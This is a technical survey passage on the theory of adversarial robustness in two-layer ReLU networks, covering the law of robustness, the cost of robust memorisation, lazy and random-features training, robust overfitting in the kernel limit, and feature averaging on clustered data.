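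Kinks on different hyperplanes cannot cancel in this way. Every hyperplane has points that lie on none of the others. Near such a point on hyperplane j, only term j switches, so the slope of f in the direction uⱼ jumps by βⱼ as the input crosses. The slopes on both sides lie between −L and L, so |βⱼ| is at most 2L. For example, coefficients of 10⁶ and −10⁶ on two nearly parallel hyperplanes cancel on either side of the pair, but the slope between them is about 10⁶. On the sphere, the same argument bounds |βⱼ|√(1 − tⱼ²) by 2L.

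A small Lipschitz constant thus limits every coefficient in the rewritten network, however large the original weights were. A finite grid then covers all such functions, and the rest of the proof follows Bubeck and Sellke's. For networks with at most n distinct kink hyperplanes, the same bound holds with m replaced by the number of those hyperplanes plus one, so duplicate neurons do not help.

The argument fails in dimension two, when the inputs lie on a circle. A line crosses a circle at only two points, and other neurons can have kinks at the same points. Shmalo gives an example with four points A, B, C and D in order along an arc. Four neurons are active on the arcs AD, BD, BC and AC, with signs +, −, + and −. Two kinks of opposite sign meet at each point and cancel. As B approaches A and C approaches D, the Lipschitz constant shrinks towards zero while each neuron's kinks keep their size.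 On a sphere in three dimensions, each plane cuts out a circle, and two different circles meet in at most two points, so every circle has a point that no other kink touches.

The logarithm weakens the bound considerably at realistic sizes. With d = 3,072, n = 50,000 and both constants set to 1, it lowers the bound from 10 to 2.0 for m = 500, and from 1 to 0.18 for m = 50,000. L is always at least 1, because two inputs with opposite labels are at most 2 apart on the unit sphere and their outputs differ by 2. With these values, the theorem gives a stronger bound than 1 only below about 1,900 neurons. Whether the logarithm can be removed is still an open question.

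### A smooth network with one or two neurons per sample

Shmalo also constructs a network of width 2n that shows the law is close to tight when m is about n. It is

f(x) = Σᵢ yᵢ r(xᵢ·x),

where r(u) is 0 up to u = 3/4 and then rises in a straight line to 1 at u = 1. Two ReLU neurons produce each ramp, the second one only to stop the rise beyond u = 1. On the unit sphere u never exceeds 1, so the second neuron is always inactive and n neurons are enough.

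If every pair of training inputs has an inner product of at most 1/8 in absolute value, the regions where the ramps are active do not overlap, so at most one term varies at any point and L is below 5. Random inputs meet this condition once d exceeds a constant times log n. For 50,000 random points in 3,072 dimensions, it holds with probability above 99%, since 1/8 is about seven standard deviations of the inner product. No similar construction is known for widths far below n.

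The network is also robust on its training data. Its output keeps the correct sign until the inner product with xᵢ falls to 3/4, at an l2 distance of about 0.71. But like Zhang and colleagues' reference network, it only stores the training samples and outputs zero on almost every new input. If the true label were the sign of the first coordinate, a linear classifier would be right everywhere, while this network would make no useful predictions on new inputs, despite its small Lipschitz constant and absence of robust training errors.

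### The cost of robust memorisation

Another kind of lower bound concerns how large a network must be to correctly classify a whole ball around every training sample, and it does not involve noise or Lipschitz constants. Gao and colleagues used the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. They showed that if a class can robustly fit any n samples in d dimensions whose differently labelled balls do not overlap, its VC dimension is at least of order nd. Without the robustness requirement, some architectures can fit the samples with a VC dimension of at most order n log n. For n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, these are about 1.5×10⁸ and 5.4×10⁵, ignoring constants.

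An l2 example with two samples shows how a factor of d can arise. Let s be a vector whose d coordinates are each +1 or −1, and suppose the samples are s, labelled +1, and −s, labelled −1. They are 2√d apart, so balls of radius just under √d around them do not overlap. The sample labelled sᵢ has i-th coordinate +1, so it is at distance √(d − 1) from the i-th unit vector, which therefore lies in its ball. A network that is robust on both balls must then give the d unit vectors the labels s₁, …, s_d. Since s can be any such vector, networks that can robustly fit every such pair of samples must be able to label d points in any way.

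This example needs balls that almost touch. In 3,072 dimensions, the attack radius has to exceed 99.98% of the largest possible one. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, worked out how the cost depends on this ratio, mainly for l2 attacks. Let λ be the attack radius divided by half the smallest distance between differently labelled samples, so that robust fitting is possible only for λ below 1. They construct a dataset for which the first hidden layer needs at least

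λ²·min(n − 1, d)

neurons. At CIFAR-10's size this is 31 neurons for λ = 0.1 and 768 for λ = 0.5. For l-infinity attacks with λ between 1/2 and 1, they prove that some datasets require min(n − 1, d) neurons, or 3,072 here.

They also lowered the number of parameters known to be enough for any dataset under l2 attack. The table omits constants, logarithms and the d weights that even one first-layer neuron needs.

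| Ratio λ | Range at CIFAR-10's size | Sufficient parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/(5n√d) | Up to 7×10⁻⁸ | √n |
| Up to 1/(5√d) | Up to 0.0036 | n·d^(1/4)·λ^(1/2) |
| Between 1/(5√d) and 1 | 0.0036 to 1 | n·d²·λ⁴ |

In the first row, robustness requires no extra parameters, because ordinary fitting also takes about √n, but the attack is negligible. The middle row allows an arbitrarily small error. At λ = 0.5, the lower bound is about 2.4 million parameters and the upper bound about 30 billion, so the number needed is still very uncertain.

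Kim and colleagues allow networks of any depth, so their lower bounds apply to two-layer networks, but their upper bounds may not. Depth also changes how many parameters a given VC dimension requires. With unrestricted depth, the VC dimension of a network with P parameters is at most of order P², so a VC dimension of nd requires only about √(nd) parameters. That is about 12,400 here, roughly the number in a network with four hidden neurons. For a fixed depth, the VC dimension is at most of order P log P, as Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2019) proved in *Nearly-Tight VC-Dimension and Pseudodimension Bounds for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*. A two-layer network then needs roughly 3,000 neurons, ignoring constants, though only for the worst dataset with nearly touching balls.

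### An exponential size for robust test accuracy

Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) proved in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning Is Difficult* that a ReLU network may need a size exponential in d to achieve low robust error on new inputs, even when the classes are well separated and a linear classifier makes no errors on unperturbed inputs.

A counting argument shows how robustness can require many neurons. Suppose the first d − 1 coordinates of each input are 0 or 1, giving N = 2^(d−1) corners of a cube, each with an arbitrary label. The last coordinate is slightly above 1/2 for label +1 and slightly below 1/2 for label −1, so a linear classifier can predict the label from that coordinate alone. An l-infinity attack of radius 0.3 can reset it to exactly 1/2, after which only the corner determines the label. The attack cannot turn one corner into another, so a robust classifier exists,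 but it must store the labels of nearly all N corners.

A class with VC dimension N/10 can produce at most about 2^(0.48N) different labellings of the corners. At most about 2^(0.95N) of the 2^N possible labellings differ from one of these on 10% of corners or fewer. So there is some labelling for which every network in the class has a robust test error above 10%. Avoiding this requires a VC dimension above N/10. Since the VC dimension is at most of order P², where P is the number of parameters, P must be at least of order 2^(d/2), which is about 10¹¹⁸ for MNIST's 784 dimensions.

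The labels in this example have no pattern, so learning them would also require an infeasibly large training set. If only k coordinates varied, the required network size would be exponential in k instead of d. The bound therefore rules out a robustness guarantee for all well-separated data with networks of practical size, but it is little evidence about images whose labels follow simpler rules.

### From lower bounds to trained networks

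The law of robustness weakens quickly as label noise falls. Shmalo's general bound is proportional to Δ, which cannot exceed σ². If 1% of ±1 labels are flipped at random, σ² is about 0.04. The order-10 bound for n = 50,000 and m = 500 then falls to 0.4 even without the logarithm, so it is weaker than the simple bound of 1. On a cleanly labelled dataset, the law gives little reason to expect a narrow network to be fragile.

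The view also depends on how the inputs are distributed. For arbitrary bounded distributions, *A Law of Robustness Beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) proves a lower bound of order n^(1/d) on the Lipschitz constant L. This bound does not depend on the width, and at CIFAR-10's size n^(1/d) is 1.004.

The choice of norm is another limitation. A lower bound on the l2 Lipschitz constant also holds for l-infinity, but the l-infinity constant can be up to √d times larger, or 55 times for CIFAR-10. A wide network with a small l2 Lipschitz constant may therefore still change sharply under an l-infinity attack.

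Even where the law applies, training does not necessarily make wider networks much smoother. Shmalo trained two-layer networks on 192 random inputs in 24 dimensions, with random labels and a penalty that favoured a small Lipschitz constant. At widths 24, 96 and 384 the measured constants were 5.52, 4.88 and 4.75, a total drop of only 14%, while √(n/m) fell from 2.83 to 0.71. The penalty only approximated the Lipschitz constant and the optimisation did not reach its true minimum, so smoother networks of those widths may exist.

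A small Lipschitz constant does not ensure low robust test error either. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, compare the two for squared loss under l2 attacks of radius ρ. If the ordinary training loss is T, the robust training loss is at most

(√T + Lρ)².

The robust test loss is at least σ², because the noise is unpredictable. For a network that fits random labels exactly with L = 5 and ρ = 0.1, the robust training loss is at most 0.25 and the robust test loss is at least 1. Reducing L lowers the first bound but not the second, so among networks that fit noise, smoother ones have a larger guaranteed gap between training and test loss.

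More and colleagues then ask what a robust generalisation gap implies about L. For all bounded Lipschitz functions, they recover a bound of order n^(1/d). For functions with small robust loss, the bound also depends on ρ and on how small that loss is. Neither bound depends directly on the number of parameters, so neither supports the view that robustness requires width. The second bound is informative only if Δ exceeds 2C·n^(−1/d), where C is an unspecified constant that depends on d. For CIFAR-10, n^(−1/d) is 0.996 and Δ is at most 1, so C would have to be below about 0.5.

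For classifiers the Lipschitz constant has a more basic flaw. Dividing every output weight by ten divides L by ten without changing a single prediction. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, avoid this by measuring the average l2 distance from an input to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently, which they call class stability. They assume isoperimetric data and a finite class of classifiers, and let p be the logarithm of the number of classifiers, which plays the role of a parameter count. If the training error is lower by Δ than the best test error in the class, then for p ≥ n and large d, stability is at most of order

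(1/Δ)·√(p/(nd)).

With p = md this is √(m/n)/Δ, so high stability again requires about one neuron per sample. The result concerns average distances rather than the steepest slope, so it is closer to robust error. It still assumes that the best classifier in the class makes errors on fresh data. Von Berg and colleagues extend the result to ordinary networks with continuous weights by again bounding the weights and replacing stability with the average size of the output divided by its Lipschitz constant.

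Their experiments agree with the predicted direction. They trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers and widths from 128 to 2,048 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, until training accuracy reached at least 99%. On CIFAR-10, stability rose with width and then levelled off, as did ordinary test accuracy, which stayed around 50%. They estimated stability by attacking each input at increasing radii, so a failed attack could make a network look more stable than it was. These networks were deeper than two layers and had no adversarial training, so the results do not show that width helps PGD training in a two-layer network.

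Von Berg and colleagues leave open whether overparameterisation is also sufficient for stability. They cite *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, in which Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023) proved that for regression it can be sufficient in the NTK regime, but not in a random features model, which trains only the output weights. Models with enough parameters can therefore differ in robustness depending on which weights they train.

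## The view that excess width harms robustness

The most exact evidence that extra width can harm robustness comes from the random features model, which trains only the output weights. In *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, Hassani and Javanmard (2022) derived a formula for this model's robust test error after adversarial training and found that the error often rises with width.

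### The robust risk of a random features network

The inputs have d independent Gaussian coordinates of variance 1. The label is β·x plus noise of variance σ², where β has unit length. The network is

f(x) = Σᵣ aᵣ s(wᵣ·x), with s(z) = max(0, z) − 1/√(2π).

The wᵣ are fixed random unit vectors, and the subtracted constant gives each neuron an average output of zero. Training sets the m output weights aᵣ to minimise the average squared error under the worst l2 perturbation of length ρ. This problem is convex in the aᵣ. A typical input has length √d, so at d = 784 a perturbation with ρ = 1 is 1/28 as long as the input. The formula becomes exact as n, d and m grow in fixed proportion. Overparameterisation here means m exceeds n.

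The derivation starts by solving for the attack. A perturbation of fixed length cannot line up with many random directions at once, so it switches only a negligible share of the neurons. The network is then almost linear inside the ball, and the worst error at x is close to

|y − f(x)| + ρG,

where G is the length of the gradient of f at x. Hassani and Javanmard show that G is nearly the same at almost every input.

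They then replace the neurons with simpler features. On Gaussian inputs, the nonlinear part of each neuron's output behaves like independent noise, so the network has the same risk as a linear model with features ½wᵣ·x plus noise of variance 0.09. The residual y − f(x) becomes Gaussian. If its variance is M², which is the ordinary test error, averaging the square of the worst error gives

robust risk = M² + 2√(2/π)·ρMG + ρ²G².

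The remaining task is to find the M and G that training reaches. A comparison theorem for Gaussian processes reduces this from an optimisation over m weights to one over five numbers. In simulations with d = 100 and n = 300, gradient descent on the worst-case training loss matched the formula closely.

### How the risk changes with width

Without an attack, the test error peaks at m = n and then falls, reaching its minimum at infinite width. Under attack, with three samples per input dimension and no label noise, the robust risk for ρ up to 0.5 is lowest at some finite width above n and rises beyond it. With label noise of σ² = 0.5, the same happens for ρ up to 0.05.

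More data per dimension strengthens the case against width. For ρ = 0.1 and 100 or 1,000 samples per dimension, the risk at one noise level rises with width over the whole range that Hassani and Javanmard plot. At another noise level, the best network has fewer neurons than samples once there are at least ten samples per dimension.

For ρ of 1 or more and three samples per dimension, the trained network does worse at every width than a model that always predicts zero. But an attack this large is at least as strong as the signal. With no noise and ρ = 1, predicting zero (M = 1, G = 0) and predicting the true function β·x (M = 0, G = 1) both have a risk of 1. The best compromise, ½β·x, has a risk of 0.90, so even somebody who knew β could improve on predicting zero by only 10%.

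The formula suggests why width hurts under weaker attacks. Training minimises the average of (|yᵢ − f(xᵢ)| + ρG)² over the samples. G is about the same on training and fresh inputs, so the training loss fully reflects the effect of a steep function. But it understates the residuals on fresh data, because a network with many output weights can fit chance patterns in the sample. Training a wider network can therefore lead to a steeper function with smaller training residuals, and part of that reduction in residuals disappears on fresh data. Hassani and Javanmard also point out that a narrower network may fit the samples less closely and have a smaller Lipschitz constant. This is compatible with the law of robustness, which applies only to networks that fit noise.

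The result is weaker evidence about networks that train their hidden weights. In the random features model, each new neuron has a fixed random direction that training cannot turn towards β. If it could, two neurons would be enough to represent β·x, because s(β·x) − s(−β·x) = β·x. A wider network can also reproduce any narrower one by setting the extra output weights to zero, so the harm comes from which function training selects. Hassani and Javanmard let the penalty on the weights shrink to zero, and a larger penalty might lead to a better function. Their curves are therefore evidence against training many fixed features without regularisation, rather than against width itself.

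### Attacks that preserve the correct answer

In the example above, the true function had a risk of 1 because the attack changed β·x while the label stayed the same. The usual robust error counts such cases as failures of the model. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, separate these cases by restricting the attacker to perturbations that leave the true score, and so the true label, unchanged.

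When the true rule is linear with weights w*, these are the perturbations orthogonal to w*. A linear classifier with weights ŵ is vulnerable to them only through the part of ŵ that is orthogonal to w*. For noiseless labels and l2 attacks, a restricted attacker with radius ρ causes the same error as an unrestricted attacker with radius ρ·sin φ, where φ is the angle between ŵ and w*. If ŵ and w* have a correlation of 0.95, the restricted attacker needs about 3.2 times the unrestricted attacker's radius to cause the same error.

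Vilucchio and colleagues study overparameterisation with a model in which the true label depends on d hidden variables and the learner sees p features that combine those variables with noise. In high dimensions, this model behaves like a two-layer network with frozen hidden weights, where p corresponds to the width. When p exceeds d, perturbing the hidden variables cannot change the features along p − d directions. A classifier that puts most of its weight in those directions is harder to attack.

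They conclude that the effect of overparameterisation depends on the error measure and the regime. More parameters can improve overall robustness while making some subsets of inputs more vulnerable, and trends over a finite range can reverse when overparameterisation becomes extreme. The robust risk therefore does not always rise with width, even with fixed features.

### One gradient step against a lazy network

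In lazy training the hidden weights do move, but only slightly. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, showed that this can leave a network almost completely fragile. Their network is

f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵣ aᵣ max(0, wᵣ·x),

where the aᵣ are fixed random signs, the wᵣ start as standard Gaussian vectors and inputs have length 1. The theorem covers every network in which each wᵣ lies within C₀/√m of its starting value, for a constant C₀. It does not depend on how training found the weights, so it also applies to adversarial training that stays within this distance.

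For any fixed input x, with high probability over the random start, all of these networks change their prediction when x moves to x + η∇f(x). Here |η| = C/‖∇f(x)‖² for a constant C, and the sign of η is chosen to move the output past zero. The perturbation has length C/‖∇f(x)‖, which is of order 1/√d. Relative to the input, this is the same size as a constant ρ in the random features model.

The proof compares the size of the output with the size of its gradient. At initialisation, f(x) is a sum of m random terms divided by √m, so it is of order 1, and moving every neuron by C₀/√m changes it by at most C₀. The gradient is a sum of about m/2 random vectors of length √d, divided by √m, so its length is about √(d/2), or 20 for d = 784. Moving the neurons this far can change the gradient by only a constant, plus a small contribution from the roughly √m neurons that might switch on or off. A step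 of length c/√d therefore changes the output by about 0.7c, which flips the prediction if c is large enough. Wang and colleagues also show that the gradient changes by much less than √d over such a short step.

This last part of the proof requires a width between d^2.4 and exp(d^0.24), up to constants. If both constants are 1, no width satisfies both limits until d reaches about three million. At d = 784, the lower limit would be 8.8 million and the upper limit 141. The theorem therefore applies to very high dimensions, and the evidence for networks of ordinary size comes from experiments.

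For any distribution of inputs on the unit sphere, the theorem implies a robust error of at least 90% with probability at least 1 − 10γ, where γ is the chance that the attack fails at a single fixed input. Averaged over random starts, the attack fails on at most a fraction γ of inputs, so by Markov's inequality it fails on more than 10% of them with probability at most 10γ.

Wang and colleagues tested PGD adversarial training on the digits 0 and 1 from MNIST, shrinking the images to vary the number of pixels, d. After each update, they projected the weights back to within a set distance of their initial values. With m = 1,000 neurons and a distance of 10/√m, robust test accuracy dropped to zero once the l2 size of the perturbation slightly exceeded 5/√d, which is 0.18 for full-size images.

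They then fixed the perturbation at 0.2 on full-size images and varied the width m and the distance the hidden weights could move. At each width, networks whose weights could move slightly more than 25/√m became fully robust against PGD, while accuracy quickly fell to zero at smaller distances. For 1,000 neurons, 25/√m is 0.79, less than 3% of a weight vector's typical starting length of 28. Networks of the same width can thus be completely fragile or completely robust on this easy task, depending on a small difference in how far their hidden weights may move.

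### How lazy networks can still fit data robustly

Zhang and colleagues proved that a wide network can fit its training data robustly without moving far from its starting weights, which seems to contradict the vulnerability theorem. The conflict remains even though their result concerns training data, because the theorem holds at any fixed input, including a training sample, when the starting weights are drawn independently of the samples, as they are here. If the n training samples are treated as the whole distribution, the robust training error must also be at least 90%.

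The disagreement comes from how far the weights are allowed to move. The table gives these distances in units where the hidden weights start as standard Gaussian vectors.

| Theorem | Distance each neuron may move | Inputs covered | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | C₀/√m, with C₀ constant | Any fixed input | One gradient step flips the prediction |
| Gao and colleagues | About R/√m, with R as large as needed | Training samples | Loss under the training attack gets close to the best worst-case loss nearby |
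| Zhang and colleagues | R/m^(1/6) | Training samples | Loss under the training attack becomes small |

At a width of one million, Zhang and colleagues limit the distance the weights can move in training to 0.1R, and Wang and colleagues limit it to 0.001C₀. Both limits shrink as the network widens, so both networks stay nearly linear in their weights. But in Zhang and colleagues' scaling, the random starting output and its slope shrink with width, by a factor of m^(−1/3), while the neurons together can still change the output by up to R. In Wang and colleagues' scaling, the slope of the random starting function stays near √(d/2), and training within the permitted distance cannot remove it.

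Gao and colleagues use the same 1/√m scaling as Wang and colleagues, so the value of R matters. If R is a constant, even the best network in the neighbourhood is fragile, and convergence to its loss guarantees little. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest that Gao and colleagues may be wrong to assume a robust network nearby. A larger R avoids this objection. A perturbation of length ρ changes the starting output by about ρ√(d/2), so if R is well above that, the learned part can outweigh the random part. Gao and colleagues' own existence result also uses widths exponential in d, which exceed the upper limit of exp(d^0.24).

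A different initialisation can also remove the random starting function altogether. Suppose the neurons start in cancelling pairs, as in Chizat and colleagues' experiments, with the same weights w and output signs +1 and −1. Choose a direction v of unit length, and move the first neuron to w + cv and the second to w − cv. The pair then contributes

max(0, (w + cv)·x) − max(0, (w − cv)·x),

which is positive or zero when v·x is positive, and negative or zero when v·x is negative. With enough random pairs, some neuron is active at every input, and the network makes exactly the same predictions as the linear classifier v·x, however small c is. If that classifier separates unit-length data with a margin of 0.3, the network withstands every l2 perturbation shorter than 0.3 in any dimension.

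The vulnerability theorem assumes that the neurons are initialised independently, so it does not cover this network. A wide network can therefore be robust while its weights stay arbitrarily close to their starting values, at least when a linear classifier would also be robust. The fragility that Wang and colleagues found comes from a random function that training has not outweighed.

### Robust overfitting in the kernel limit

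Even without a random starting function, a very wide network may lose its robustness if it trains for too long. Fu and Wang (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, analysed adversarial training with squared loss as width tends to infinity. In ordinary training, the vector of residuals on the n samples shrinks by the matrix factor exp(−Kt), where K contains the NTK values between samples and t is the training time. Fu and Wang show that adversarial training changes this factor to

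exp(−K·T(t)),

where T(t) is a diagonal matrix that gives each sample its own effective training time. A stronger attack on a sample makes its effective time pass faster.

If every effective time grows without limit and the attack is weak enough, both factors tend to zero. Adversarial training then converges to the same function as ordinary training, so any robustness it adds is lost at convergence. Fu and Wang offer this as an explanation of robust overfitting and why early stopping helps.

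The argument depends on an unusual attack, which follows the gradient of the loss uphill from the clean input for a fixed time rather than searching a ball. For squared loss, this gradient is proportional to f(x) − y, so once the network fits a sample exactly, the attack leaves that sample unchanged. PGD with a random start would usually begin at a point where the loss is nonzero and could increase it from there. The theorem also requires a smooth activation, which excludes ReLU, so it does not prove that wide ReLU networks lose robustness in this way under PGD training.

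Fu and Wang's experiments do show how much the training times matter when the kernel is fixed. They used 12,000 CIFAR-10 training images and l-infinity attacks of radius 8/255. The infinite-width limit of a network with three fully connected layers, trained to convergence without attacks, had a robust test accuracy of 2.8%. When they instead used attacked held-out images to choose each sample's effective training time, robust accuracy rose to 23.5%. A finite network reached 26.9% after adversarial training. Both infinite-width models used the same kernel, so neither width nor the features can explain the difference between them.

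### Early stopping and the minimum-norm interpolant

In *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, Hou, Peng and Yang (2026) proved that when a network is trained without attacks, the stopping time can determine whether it is robust. They study regression in a fixed dimension d, with noisy labels and l2 attacks of radius ρ at test time. Their theory covers ReLU networks with two or more hidden layers, trained in the lazy regime from an initial output of exactly zero.

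The adversarial risk is the average squared difference between the network's output at the worst perturbed input and the true function at the original input. Over a class of functions with smoothness s, the lowest risk that any method can guarantee, known as the minimax risk, is of order

ρ^(2·min(1, s)) + n^(−2s/(2s+d)).

The first term reflects how much the true function can vary inside the ball. The second is the usual error from learning from n noisy samples. Hou and colleagues prove that if s exceeds d/2, a sufficiently wide network achieves an error of this order when training stops at time n^((d+1)/(2s+d)).

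If training continues forever, the network converges to the minimum-norm interpolant. This function passes through every noisy label and is otherwise as smooth as possible, as measured by the kernel's own norm. Its adversarial risk is at least of order

σ²·log(nρ^d),

which grows without limit if nρ^d does. The reason is that an attacker can move a test input to any training point inside the ball, where the network reproduces the noise in that point's label. With k such points and Gaussian noise, the largest squared error is about 2σ²·log k, and k is proportional to nρ^d.

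The same lower bound applies at any finite time after n^(1+6/d). For d = 2, s = 1.5 and n = 10,000, the optimal stopping time is about 250, while the bound applies only after 10¹⁶. The theorem does not establish how quickly robustness declines between those times.

Low ordinary test error does not prevent this failure. Hou and colleagues examined a kernel with an added narrow spike, for which the interpolant's ordinary error tends to zero as n grows. Its adversarial risk still diverges because an attacker can move inputs onto the spikes around noisy training points, which are too narrow to affect the average error. In an experiment closer to the two-layer case, they trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 neurons on ten noisy points in one dimension. The adversarial risk fell and then rose, and the final function had sharp peaks at the training points.

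The bound is weak in high dimensions. With n = 50,000 and ρ = 0.1, nρ^d is 5 for four input dimensions but 0.5 for five, which makes the logarithm negative. In the theorem, the harm comes from fitting noise, since the same very wide network attains the best possible rate when training stops early enough. Hou and colleagues leave open what happens at finite width, or when the kernel changes during training because the hidden neurons learn features.

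## What networks with few neurons learn, and when it is robust

Networks with fixed or barely moving features can be fragile because of their random starting directions. A small network whose neurons learn from the data can instead be fragile because it learns directions that classify well but are easy to attack. The clearest theory concerns clustered data, where one neuron per cluster is enough for robustness but standard training finds a different solution. None of the theorems on clusters or two-neuron networks involves adversarial training, but the experiments on superposition use both standard and adversarial training.

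### A robust network with one neuron per cluster

In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) study inputs from k Gaussian clusters. Each cluster has a centre μⱼ of length √d and a single label yⱼ, and each input is its cluster's centre plus noise of standard deviation σ ≤ 1 in each coordinate. The centres are nearly orthogonal, so any two are about √(2d) apart. No classifier can withstand l2 perturbations of order larger than √d, because these could move an input into another cluster.

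A network with k neurons achieves this order:

f(x) = Σⱼ yⱼ max(0, 4μⱼ·x/d − 2).

At the centre μⱼ, neuron j receives an input of 4 − 2 = 2. The other neurons receive about −2 and stay inactive. On a fresh input, exactly one neuron is active with high probability, so the slope of f is only 4/√d. Frei and colleagues prove that a perturbation must then be longer than √d/8 to change the prediction.

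The width k does not depend on the number of samples n. This does not contradict the law of robustness, because all inputs in a cluster have the same label and there is no label noise to fit.

### Why gradient flow finds a fragile network

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Frei and colleagues apply it to both layers of a two-layer ReLU network of any width, with the logistic or exponential loss and at least k(ln d)² samples. If the training loss ever falls below 1/n, the weights converge in direction to a network that classifies nearly all fresh inputs correctly. But a perturbation of order

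√(d/(c²k))

changes its prediction on nearly all of them, where c is the share of clusters in the smaller class. If c stays constant as k grows, the trained network is less robust than the k-neuron construction by a factor of order √k.

An attacker can fool the network by subtracting the same multiple of Σⱼ yⱼμⱼ from every positive input and adding it to every negative one. This perturbation works against every network that gradient flow could reach, so changing the width or the starting weights doesn't prevent the attack.

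The proof starts from a theorem by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky on where gradient flow ends up. The weights converge in direction to a KKT point, which satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum, of the problem

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training sample i.

At such a point, each hidden neuron is a weighted sum of training samples,

wᵣ = aᵣ Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ sᵢᵣ xᵢ,

where λᵢ is at least zero and sᵢᵣ is 1 if neuron r is active on sample i and 0 if it is inactive. Frei and colleagues show that every cluster receives a total coefficient of the same order in these sums. The output near any input is therefore sensitive to all k centres, whereas the robust construction is sensitive to only one.

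The problem minimises the size of the weights, which is different from maximising the distance an attacker must move an input. The difference is large when the training set consists of k exactly orthogonal centres, half in each class. Scaled to give outputs of ±1, the robust construction has a ½‖θ‖² of about k, mainly because of its biases. Two neurons, each pointing along the sum of one class's centres, produce the same outputs with a ½‖θ‖² of √(2k/d). For k = 10 and d = 3,072, the two values are about 10 and 0.08.

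*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) had already proved a similar result for attacks on nearly orthogonal training points, with fewer samples than input dimensions. Frei and colleagues extended it to new inputs and much larger training sets, but their conditions are still restrictive. With exactly orthogonal centres, they allow at most nine clusters when d = 3,072 and σ = 1/√d, and even two clusters require d to be at least about 1.4 million when σ = 1.

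The networks are fragile even though the classes are well separated. With σ = 1/√d, inputs lie within a distance of order 1 of their centres. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training sample, would withstand perturbations of order √d on the same data.

### Feature averaging

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, identified the fragile network that gradient descent reaches from small starting weights. They fix the output weights and train the hidden layer on exactly orthogonal clusters. Every neuron with a positive output weight turns towards the sum of the positive centres, S₊, and every neuron with a negative output weight turns towards the sum of the negative centres, S₋. Up to scale, the whole network then behaves like two neurons,

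f(x) = max(0, S₊·x) − max(0, S₋·x).

While the weights are small, the output is close to zero for every input, so all samples affect the weight updates nearly equally. Training moves a positive neuron towards every positive cluster on which it is active, since the class labels do not distinguish between these clusters.

Unlike Frei and colleagues' theorem, this one applies after a finite number of steps. It assumes a width proportional to k, at least order k⁷ samples and an input dimension of at least order k¹⁰. For ten clusters, that minimum dimension is 10¹⁰ if the constant is 1. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in a much smaller experiment with ten clusters, ten neurons, 1,000 samples and d = 3,072. Each neuron had nearly the same angle to all five centres of its class.

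### The smallest successful perturbation

The cost of averaging can be calculated exactly at a positive centre, x = μ₁, when the centres are orthogonal. The averaged network outputs d there. An attacker can subtract 1/k of every positive centre and add 1/k of every negative centre. Each of these k changes lowers the output by d/k, so together they bring it to zero. They are orthogonal and each has length √d/k, which gives a total length of

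√k · √d/k = √(d/k).

No shorter perturbation works, because S₊·x − S₋·x must fall by d and its slope has length √(kd).

In Frei and colleagues' k-neuron network, the output at μ₁ is 2. Small moves towards the negative centres have no effect, because the neurons for those centres receive −2 and remain inactive. The smallest perturbation that brings the output to zero subtracts half of μ₁ and has length √d/2. To make the output negative, the attacker must also add slightly more than half of a negative centre, for a total length just over √(d/2), which is half the distance between two centres.

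For d = 3,072, a perturbation of length 27.7 is needed to bring the k-neuron network's output to zero, regardless of the number of clusters. For the averaged network, the length falls from 17.5 with ten clusters to 5.5 with 100 and 1.8 with 1,000. The two lengths are equal at four clusters, and with fewer clusters the averaged network is more robust by this measure.

The k-neuron network's robustness depends on its bias of −2, which suppresses small activations, as well as on pointing each neuron at a single centre. Without biases, the neurons for negative clusters would respond to arbitrarily small perturbations, and an attacker could add a little of every negative centre. With k₋ negative clusters, the output would then reach zero at a distance of √(d/(k₋ + 1)), or 22.6 for ten clusters in two equal classes.

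### Training with cluster labels

Finer labels can make gradient descent learn the centres separately. Li and colleagues label each training sample with its cluster and train a two-layer network with one group of neurons per cluster. A softmax turns the k outputs into probabilities, and the network predicts the class whose clusters have the larger total probability. Each group must therefore respond more strongly to its own cluster than to the others in its class. Under the same data assumptions, every neuron turns towards one centre, and the two-class predictions withstand perturbations of order √d. The network has no biases to filter out weak responses, but the softmax has a similar effect.

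The finer labels alone do not guarantee robustness, which also depends on which solution gradient descent finds. Li and colleagues construct another network in which the neuron for cluster j points along μⱼ plus the sum of all centres in its class. This network fits the cluster labels almost perfectly, but perturbations of order √(d/k) make it misclassify nearly every input.

An experiment on CIFAR-10 tested the effect of finer labels by comparing training on the ten original classes with training on two merged classes. The model was a two-layer ReLU network of width 30 on top of a pre-trained image network, ResNet18, and each original class's centre was its average feature vector. Training on two classes produced neurons that averaged the centres of several original classes, while training on ten produced neurons that mostly matched individual classes.

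The robustness experiments used full ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, where the two merged classes were odd and even digits. Under l2 PGD attacks, networks trained with ten labels had higher robust test accuracy than those trained with two as the attack radius increased. These networks are much deeper than two layers, so the comparison does not establish that feature averaging caused the difference. The method also needs meaningful finer labels, which were available here because the two-class tasks came from ten-class datasets.

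### A polynomial ReLU

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, keep the two class labels and change the activation instead. In their network, neuron r contributes

aᵣ max(0, wᵣ·x)^p / ‖wᵣ‖^(p−1),

which is an ordinary ReLU neuron for p = 1. For an input of length 1, a larger p multiplies the ReLU output by cos^(p−1) of the angle between the input and the neuron. The neuron therefore responds much less to inputs that point in other directions.

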